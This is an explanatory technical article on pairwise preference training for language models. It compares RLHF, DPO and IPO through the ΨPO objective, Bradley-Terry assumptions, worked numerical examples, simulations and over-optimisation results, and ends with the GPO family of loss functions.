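# Pairwise Preferences as a Common Framework for RLHF and Direct Preference Training

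## From pairwise comparisons to a trained model

In preference training, developers show raters two or more responses to the same prompt, record which response the raters prefer, and adjust a language model to produce responses of the preferred kind more often. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference training mainly affects style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify.

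The best-known method for training a model on pairwise comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same data with a simpler procedure. Both methods, and many related ones, start from the probability that a randomly chosen rater, either a person or an AI judge, prefers one response to another.

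### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Developers could instead ask raters to score each response from 1 to 10 and train the model towards high scores, but one rater may give a 7 where another gives the same response a 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difficulty to grounding, because a rater who judges an item alone has no reference point and is solely responsible for staying consistent, whereas a comparison provides a reference point. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) traces this observation to Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement and adds that AI judges are also more reliable when they compare two candidates than when they score each alone.

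*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested pairwise comparison against rubric scoring with 51 practising lawyers. A language model wrote legal work at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers either compared two pieces or scored each piece against a rubric written for the task by legal experts. In the comparisons, the lawyers chose the piece of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores put the pieces in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

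That experiment compared pairwise judgments with a detailed rubric, so it is weak evidence about how they compare with a single overall mark. The better pieces also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which piece was longer and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better piece was associated with length, though they add that good legal work may need more words. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) raises a related concern that side-by-side comparison can magnify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style when AI models are the judges. The main argument for comparisons is therefore that raters can make them quickly and consistently, but consistent raters may still be responding to length or style rather than quality.

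### What one record holds

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. In the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The rejected response advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

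The record does not show how strongly the rater preferred one response to the other. Some projects collect graded answers, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but as Lambert notes, they still reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train a reward model on it. The record also does not show whether the preferred response is correct, because the rater only judged it better than the other one, and both may be wrong. The three parts do not identify the rater either, so two records that contradict each other may come from two people who disagree or from one person who made a mistake.

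### Origins and current use

Learning from comparisons began outside language. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced it in 2011 as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Later work usually cites a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, as the origin of RLHF. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a reward, so the researchers wanted to learn one from people. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers trained a neural network to infer a reward from these choices and used a standard algorithm to train the agent to maximize that reward, while new comparisons kept arriving.

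With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. In a separate task, 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give them consistently than to give consistent scores. When they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent could learn bizarre behaviour, a problem that later work keeps returning to. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced extremely long rallies.

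Other researchers then applied the method to text, at first for summaries and for continuing a passage in a given style. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general requests to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs and trained the language model to score highly on it, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to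 the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values more broadly.

Preference training is now one stage of a longer process. The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. A common open recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows, is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preferences are still used where no program can check the outcome. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) consider RLHF especially useful for tasks whose quality is difficult or impossible to define as a metric. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, includes an RLHF stage for this kind of open-ended quality, though it uses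 an existing reward model and collects no new human labels. According to Lambert, the amounts of human and AI feedback used to train the leading models are not public.

### Terms and notation

The definitions are easiest to follow with one fixed prompt and only three possible responses, A, B and C. The same definitions apply to a real model, which can produce vastly more responses. The notation mostly follows *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) and omits the prompt.

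| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | The model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses | π(A) = 0.8 and π(B) = π(C) = 0.1: on average, eight answers in ten are A |
| Reference policy, π_ref | The model as it stood before preference training | π_ref(A) = π_ref(B) = π_ref(C) = 1/3 |
| Sampling distribution, μ | The distribution that supplied the responses raters saw | With μ at 1/3 each, two independent draws give one A and one B in two cases out of nine |
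| Preference probability, p(y ≻ y') | The chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y' | Three raters in five prefer A to B, so p(A ≻ B) = 0.6 |
| Reward, r(y) | A single number for one response, whose differences should explain the comparisons | r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1 |

The sampling distribution matches the reference policy if raters judge the reference model's own responses, but the two differ when a developer reuses a public dataset that includes responses from other models.

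Each comparison record shows only which response won, not the underlying preference probability. If p(A ≻ B) is 0.6, A is recorded as the winner with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Probabilities well away from 0 and 1 are normal. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is about the rate expected if every pair of responses split the raters 84 to 16.

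The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to preference probabilities:

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With the rewards in the table, the difference is 1, so p(A ≻ B) is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a preference probability of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 0.41. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. The formula is a fairly strong assumption about raters.

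The last ingredient is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Its measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y):

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summing over all responses y.

It is zero when the two policies are identical. For the policy and reference policy in the table it is 0.46, and for a policy that always answers A it is 1.10. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

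average reward − τ × KL(π || π_ref),

where the KL weight τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β.) Suppose that A has reward 1 and the others 0. The policy in the table then earns an average reward of 0.8. With τ = 0.1 its total is 0.75, well above the 0.33 that the unchanged reference policy gets. With τ = 2 its total is −0.12, and the model would do better not to move at all. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

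### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

In RLHF, developers first train an explicit reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They fit it so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. After that, no more human ratings are needed, at least for that round. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty.

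Direct methods fit the policy to the comparisons themselves. Take a record in which A beat B. DPO looks at how far training has moved the probability of each response from its reference value, and changes the model so that A gains relative to B. The quantity it acts on is the log-ratio gap,

log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

At the start of training, the gap is 0. For the policy in the table, it is log 2.4 − log 0.3, or about 2.08. A record influences training most when the current gap puts the two responses in the wrong order. The basic method needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training.

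When the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, both routes have the same best policy, a result derived in the next section. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues distinguish two approximations in RLHF. The first is that single scores can stand in for pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted on collected responses will also score the policy's new responses accurately. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first.

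### Two running examples

Two small invented groups of raters show what can happen to the first approximation. In the five-rater group, three raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the probability that a rater prefers the row's response to the column's. A response counts as preferred to itself half the time.

| Five raters | A | B | C | Borda score |
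|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The last column holds each response's Borda score, its average preference probability against a response drawn from μ, written p(y ≻ μ). Here μ gives each response 1/3, so the score is the plain average of the row. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Both terms come from voting theory. A is the Condorcet winner, since three in five raters prefer it to B and three in five prefer it to C. But B has the highest Borda score, because it beats C unanimously and loses to A only narrowly. The Borda score also depends on which responses the raters saw. If μ were 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for C, A would have the higher score, 0.56 to B's 0.51.

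In the three-rater cycle, the first rater ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B.

| Three raters | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle. It has no Condorcet winner because every response loses to one of the others, and when μ is 1/3 for each response, the Borda scores are all equal. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their answers are combined in one dataset.

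## One objective behind RLHF, DPO and IPO

RLHF and DPO train a policy in different ways. In October 2023, five months after the DPO paper appeared, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues posted an objective that covers both, called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). It uses preference probabilities where RLHF uses rewards. One version of it became a new method, identity preference optimisation (IPO).

### The ΨPO objective

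ΨPO looks for the policy with the highest value of

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) − τ × KL(π || π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ.

The model in training generates one response, y, which is compared with a response y' drawn from the sampling distribution. Ψ is a non-decreasing function that converts the probability that y is preferred to y' into the credit y receives. With the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, the credit is the probability itself, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 and a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009. With the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the first rise adds 0.41 and the second adds 2.31. The log-odds have no upper limit, so a preference probability of 1 gives infinite credit. Most of the differences between IPO and DPO follow from this.

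In the original ΨPO objective, Ψ acts on a preference probability, and the loss that fits a policy to actual records must be derived separately. A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, misdescribes ΨPO as a different family, made up of losses in which Ψ acts on the log-ratio gap.

### The best policy in closed form

The opponent does not depend on the policy, so each response has a fixed average credit:

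g(y) = average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over y' drawn from μ.

The ΨPO objective is then the average of g(y) under π, minus the KL penalty. This is the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward. A single number per response has come back, even though ΨPO started from pairs. But g comes straight from the preference probabilities, and nothing requires its differences to explain each comparison. (If the opponent adapts to the policy, there is no such fixed score; a later section covers methods of that kind.)

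The best policy has an exact formula. Dividing the objective by τ and merging its two parts into one logarithm gives

Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / π(y)].

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z.

The expression then equals log Z − KL(π || π*). Log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive for every other policy, so π* is the only optimum. π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's score, and dividing by Z makes the results sum to 1. A response that the reference policy never produces also has zero probability under π*, whatever its score.

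The same formula gives the best policy for RLHF when r replaces g. In the earlier example, where A has reward 1 and the others 0, the best policy with τ = 0.1 answers A more than 99.9% of the time. With τ = 2, the best policy raises the probability of A only to 0.45. Its objective value is 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the unchanged reference, so even under a strong penalty a small change is better than no change.

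### From the closed form to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by running this formula backwards. In RLHF, the reward comes first and determines the best policy, π_r. Taking logarithms and rearranging recovers the reward from the policy:

r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

On its own this is of little use, because Z is a sum over every response the model could give, and for a language model nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so the last term cancels:

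r(y) − r(y') = τ × h(y, y'),

where h(y, y') is the log-ratio gap between the two responses under π_r. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

p(y ≻ y') = σ(τ × h(y, y')).

A policy therefore implies a prediction about raters. The policy in the earlier table has a gap of 2.08 between A and B, which implies that 89% of raters prefer A to B if τ = 1, but only 55% if τ = 0.1. The same policy implies a much weaker preference at τ = 0.1 because a low KL weight lets a small difference in reward move the policy a long way.

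What remains is ordinary curve fitting. For a record in which y_w won and y_l lost, the DPO loss is

−log σ(τ × h(y_w, y_l)),

averaged over the dataset. Minimising it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the policy's own predictions. Rafailov and colleagues note that the derivation also works for full rankings of several responses, under a generalisation of Bradley-Terry called the Plackett-Luce model.

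Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to σ(−τ × h). The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the gap h is zero. It falls to 0.11 when τ × h reaches 2.08, and to less than 0.01 at 5. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so training on a record keeps widening the gap between its two responses, however well the policy predicts the preference.

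Only a record with the opposite preference can balance that push. If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer y, the average loss on that pair is lowest when σ(τ × h) = p, which gives a gap of h = log(p/(1 − p))/τ. For p = 0.6 the gap is 0.41/τ, and for p = 1 no finite gap minimizes the loss.

The derivation needs a reference policy, and a developer who reuses a public dataset may not have the model that generated its responses. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a substitute on the preferred responses first, to reduce the mismatch between π_ref and the distribution the responses came from.

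### Two equivalences that are easy to confuse

The common claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent under the Bradley-Terry model conflates two separate results that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove.

If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, ΨPO with log-odds, RLHF with the true rewards and DPO with unlimited comparisons share one optimal policy. The log-odds of p(y ≻ y') then equal r(y) − r(y'), and averaging over y' drawn from μ gives g(y) = r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the best policy. This equivalence is Proposition 1 of the ΨPO paper, and it fails without Bradley-Terry.

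The equivalence between DPO and RLHF needs weaker assumptions. Every reward function has a best policy, and every policy is the best one for some reward function, namely r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The DPO loss of a policy therefore equals the Bradley-Terry loss of the corresponding reward function. If one reward function fits the comparisons best, its policy must have the lowest DPO loss, since any policy with a lower loss would correspond to a reward function that fits better. This is true even if the best fit is poor, so Proposition 4 holds for any raters, provided that the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. It also assumes ideal training, with the same comparisons for both methods and a policy that can represent any distribution.

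In the five-rater group, RLHF and DPO give a different result from ΨPO with log-odds. Three in five raters prefer A to B and three in five prefer A to C, so Bradley-Terry would need B and C to have equal rewards. But every rater prefers B to C, so no rewards reproduce these preferences exactly. A finite best fit still exists because no response or group of responses wins all its comparisons against the rest. With μ at 1/3 for each response, the fit puts B's reward 0.31 above A's and C's reward 1.24 below A's. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, RLHF and DPO then give probabilities of 0.38 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.11 for C. ΨPO with log-odds assigns B an infinite score for its unanimous win over C, and puts all the probability on B at every τ.

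In theory, DPO and RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. A DPO user who doubts the Bradley-Terry model therefore has no reason to expect this form of RLHF to do better. A later section explains which response both methods favour when no rewards fit the preferences.

### IPO and its squared loss

IPO is ΨPO with the identity function. The average credit g(y) is then p(y ≻ μ), the response's Borda score, and the best policy is

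π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as directly optimising preference probabilities against a fixed policy, without a proxy reward. For the five raters, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, IPO gives A a probability of 0.33, B 0.65 and C 0.02. For the three-rater cycle, all Borda scores are equal, so IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged at any τ.

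A developer could estimate the Borda scores and run reinforcement learning on them, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid that cost, as DPO does. They started with the same backward step. Taking logarithms of the closed form for two responses and subtracting, so that Z cancels, gives a condition that the best policy must meet for every pair:

h(y, y') = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)) / τ.

The obvious loss is the squared error in this condition, averaged over pairs from μ. It is zero at π*, which is provably its only minimum if μ and π_ref cover the same responses and the search is limited to policies that cover those responses too.

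The difficulty is that no record contains a Borda score. It contains one outcome, I(y, y'), equal to 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. The IPO authors replaced the difference in Borda scores with this single outcome:

average of (h(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ)², with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

The two losses differ only by a constant (Proposition 3), even though the average outcome for a given pair, p(y ≻ y'), is generally not the difference between two Borda scores. This holds because the gap splits into one term for each response, h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'), where u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Expanding the squares gives the same h² in both losses, plus constants, so only the products of the gap with the target need checking.

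With the recorded outcome as target, the product is u(y) × I − u(y') × I. Hold y fixed and average over its opponents: because y' is an independent draw from μ, the average of I is exactly p(y ≻ μ). Hold y' fixed instead, and the average of I is 1 − p(y' ≻ μ). Since y and y' have the same distribution, the two parts combine into

average over y from μ of u(y) × (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1).

When the target is the Borda difference, multiplying out gives four terms. The two responses are drawn independently, so the mixed terms factor into products of averages, and the average Borda score under μ is always 1/2. The result is the same expression.

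Both halves of the argument therefore depend on independence. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the probability of pairing two responses is the product of their probabilities under μ. Real datasets may not be like this, for instance if a developer collects several responses and shows raters only selected pairs. Suppose the five raters saw A against B and A against C equally often, but never B against C. Minimising the squared loss would then give a gap of 0.1/τ in A's favour over each of the others, with B and C tied. Under independent draws, the same raters' preferences would put B first, because its unanimous win over C would count.

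A last step tidies the loss. Each record says something about both orders of the pair: the winner against the loser has outcome 1, and the loser against the winner has outcome 0. Using both reduces the noise in the estimate, and completing the square gives the loss that developers use:

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))², averaged over the dataset.

IPO thus pulls the gap for each record towards 1/(2τ), whether the gap is below or above that value. If raters judge one pair many times and a share p prefer y, the loss on that pair alone is smallest when the gap is (p − 0.5)/τ.

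Published versions of this loss differ. Chen and colleagues write β for 1/τ, so their β grows as the penalty weakens, while most DPO papers write β for τ. Another version pulls τ × h towards 1 instead of 1/2. A value of β copied from one paper to another may therefore represent a different penalty strength.

IPO also depends on the sampling distribution μ, even in cases where DPO with unlimited data does not. When Bradley-Terry holds, the DPO optimum is the same for every μ that covers all the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO then puts the responses in the right order for every such μ, but the sizes of the gaps between them vary with μ. Under some further conditions, showing raters more of the better responses widens the gaps between those responses. When Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the order can also change with μ.

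### Why near-certain preferences cause trouble

The argument for IPO is that it keeps the policy from becoming deterministic when raters agree. Suppose there are only two responses, μ and the reference policy both give each one a probability of 1/2, and raters prefer the first with probability p. The optimal policy then gives the first response a probability of σ(log(p/(1 − p))/τ) under DPO and σ((p − 0.5)/τ) under IPO. As p approaches 1, the DPO probability approaches 1 for any τ > 0, while the IPO probability approaches σ(0.5/τ), which is less than 1.

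| KL weight τ | DPO, p = 0.8 | DPO, p = 1 | IPO, p = 0.8 | IPO, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When four in five raters prefer the winner, a larger penalty τ keeps the policy closer to the reference in both DPO and IPO. When all raters prefer the winner, DPO gives the loser a probability of 0 at every τ, because τ divides an infinite difference in reward. IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1, so a larger τ still keeps the policy closer to the reference.

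Unanimous judgements are routine in a dataset, even if they would be rare among all possible raters, because most pairs get only one judgement or a few. Suppose the true probability that a rater prefers the better response is 0.8. Three independent raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater always gives an estimate of 0 or 1. One time in five, the single rater picks the worse response, and the best policy under the DPO loss then excludes the better one entirely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean that the method treats a small sample as certain knowledge.

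*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that when every response in the data appears in only one pair, every minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite gap for every pair, at any τ above zero. The penalty can slow the approach to such a minimum, but it can't make the gap finite. The problem also goes beyond overconfidence, because the loss depends only on the ratio of winner to loser. A policy can therefore reach the minimum by giving the losers zero probability, the winners almost none, and nearly all of it to responses that no rater has seen.

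Fitting a reward model to the same records also pushes the difference between the two rewards towards infinity, and Proposition 4 does not apply because it requires a finite minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which ends up underfitted, with a large but finite difference. The KL penalty in the second stage can then counteract that difference. With a difference of 3, for example, the loser keeps a probability of 0.05 at τ = 1 and 0.43 at τ = 10. DPO has no separate reward model or second stage, so it lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

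IPO builds the limit into the objective. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1. This is a drawback when the raters are unanimous for good reason. If one of two equally likely responses is dangerous and everyone rejects it, IPO with τ = 1 still produces it 38% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require lowering τ to about 0.11. DPO's solution is better in such a case, but the DPO loss treats a preference that everyone shares the same as one that a single rater expressed once.

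*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO's loss sets the same target for every preference record, whether the winner was far better or barely better. This amplifies the training signal from hard pairs, where the true difference is small, and dampens it for easy ones. The objection is strongest when each pair has only one record, because with many judgements on a pair, disagreement among raters shrinks the fitted gap by itself.

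### The three-response simulations

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested these predictions on problems small enough to check by hand. The policy chose among three responses, a, b and c, with one adjustable number for each, and the reference policy was uniform. The dataset held one record per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained with each loss for 18,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. With DPO, the policy moved to always answering a for every τ they tried. With IPO, it stayed near uniform when τ was large. IPO's exact optimum for these records at τ = 1 assigns probabilities of 0.45 to a, 0.32 to b and 0.23 to c.

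A second simulation was meant to show the reverse problem, a response c that never wins. The authors report that DPO drives c's probability to zero regardless of τ, while IPO lowers it gradually. The dataset as printed can't produce that result, because its only two records are a over b and b over a, so neither loss has a term involving c. The general claim does not depend on this simulation. If c loses once and never wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as c's probability shrinks, but the IPO loss does not. The authors expect this case to be common in real data, because a small dataset will contain many responses that appear once and lose.

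The larger simulation is more persuasive. Raters were indifferent between its 1,000 responses, so the right policy was uniform. The training data were 1,000 randomly sampled preferences. By chance, some responses had only wins and many had only losses. DPO pushed the apparent losers to probabilities as low as e^(−57), and raising τ made little difference. IPO also failed when τ was low, but it came close to the uniform policy as τ rose. In a version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 observations, both methods approached the uniform policy as data accumulated, but IPO needed only a fraction of the data DPO did.

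These experiments show that the algebra describes what an optimiser does if it runs for long enough. They leave out two things that matter for language models. The policy was a table in which one response's probability carried no information about similar responses. No run included RLHF, so the experiments did not test the explanation of why a reward model helps. The paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

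### What happened on real language models

The most direct test came from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a different loss) at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

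All three methods over-optimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as the policy moved further from the reference. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO was less prone to the problem than the others and ended closer to the reference at the same setting, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate showed little or no decline. This supports the prediction, but part of the difference in distance follows from the formulas. For pairs on which raters are nearly evenly split, the log-odds are about four times p − 0.5, so at equal τ IPO's target gap is smaller. The flatter win-rate curve of the largest IPO model is therefore better evidence than IPO's lower KL.

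Other results in the same experiments fit the overfitting explanation less well. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The model had not yet seen any record twice, so memorising individual records can't explain the decline. SLiC also performed much like DPO, although its loss stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin. If the lack of such a limit were the main cause, SLiC should have performed more like IPO.

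Another explanation, from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Their smallest example has three responses and two records, y1 over y2 and y2 over y1. The DPO loss requires only that y1 and y2 stay equally likely, so a policy that splits its answers between them is optimal, and so is one that gives nearly all its probability to y3, which nobody has judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show the same weakness in IPO with an appendix example in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss because μ leaves out one of the responses. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

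Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found less of an advantage for IPO. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on two preference datasets, trying six settings for each of three losses, and estimated win probabilities with a separate reward model on 433 prompts. Widening the gap in likelihood between better and worse responses helped only up to a point. With the 7-billion-parameter model, very large gaps went with falling win probability, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through one pass over the data. IPO's target of 1/(2τ) is finite but can evidently still be too large.

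The claim about reward models also has some experimental support. Fisch and colleagues reintroduced an explicit reward model without reinforcement learning. They trained the policy so that τ times its log-ratio gap matched the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Because those scores are finite, the gaps are finite too. IPO amounts to a special case in which the winner always scores 1 and the loser 0.

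For the test, Fisch and colleagues labelled pairs of summaries with an "oracle" reward model and built training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80% across the sets. They then scored the trained policies with the same oracle. On unbiased data, their methods did about as well as DPO and IPO. On biased data, they did significantly better, especially the versions that added a penalty to guard against errors in the reward model. This suggests that an explicit reward model can protect a policy, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had argued. But the gain appeared where the preferences were skewed, and some of it came from the penalty, so an underfitted reward is not the whole explanation.

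Over-optimisation remains a known problem for DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) starts from this problem and notes that continued training can leave a model worse than it was at the start. Several newer variants respond with pessimistic regularisation, which limits changes to the policy where the data give little support for them.

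## The family of pairwise loss functions

The DPO and IPO losses differ only in the function they apply to the log-ratio gap h. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced that function with a general function f and called the resulting family of losses GPO. The family includes DPO, IPO and SLiC, and decades of work in statistics supply further candidates for f.

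### Preference training as classification

A binary classifier takes an example and returns a number whose sign indicates the predicted class. In preference training, the example is a pair of responses, y and y', with the label +1 if the rater preferred y and −1 if the rater preferred y'. Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrong signs. But almost any small change to the classifier leaves that number the same, so an optimiser can't use it to decide which way to adjust the classifier. Statisticians instead minimise f(label × output), where f is a curve that falls as the output moves from the wrong sign to the right one.

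In RLHF, the classifier's output is the difference between two rewards. For the policy that is best under those rewards, this difference equals τ × h, so any f also gives a loss for the policy itself:

average of f(τ × h(y_w, y_l)) over the dataset.

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective for a reward function that minimises the same f applied to reward differences. This extends the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to every f, again without assuming Bradley-Terry.

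The paper lists six choices of f. In the table, z is the scaled gap τ × h. The last two columns give the z that minimizes the average loss on a single pair judged by many raters, when 80% and when 100% of them prefer the same response.

| Loss | f(z) | Method | Best z, 80% agree | Best z, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 1.39 | no finite value |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 0.6 | 1 |
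| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none at the time | 0.69 | no finite value |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none at the time | 0.6 | 1 or more |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none at the time | 1.39 | no finite value |

Two entries differ from the original methods. The squared loss here pulls τ × h towards 1, whereas IPO's original target was 1/2. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) originally included a supervised term that GPO leaves out.

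Tang and colleagues describe f as convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as z grows, but the Savage loss is not convex. It flattens out below z = −0.69. At z = −5, where the policy strongly contradicts the record, its slope is only −0.01, compared with −0.99 for the logistic loss and −148 for the exponential. A mislabelled record therefore has little influence under the Savage loss and a very large one under the exponential. For the same reason, the Savage loss is slow to correct a policy that is badly wrong. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a wider family that requires only quasi-convexity, which allows a curve to flatten like this but not to have several separate valleys. *DPO Unchained* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a DPO-style loss doesn't need to be convex.

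### How each loss acts as the gap grows

A negative slope means that training widens the gap between winner and loser, and a positive slope means that training narrows it.

| Scaled gap z | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69, slope −0.50 | 1, slope −2 | 1, slope −1 |
| 1 | 0.31, slope −0.27 | 0, slope 0 | 0, flat from here on |
| 5 | 0.007, slope −0.007 | 16, slope +8 | 0, slope 0 |

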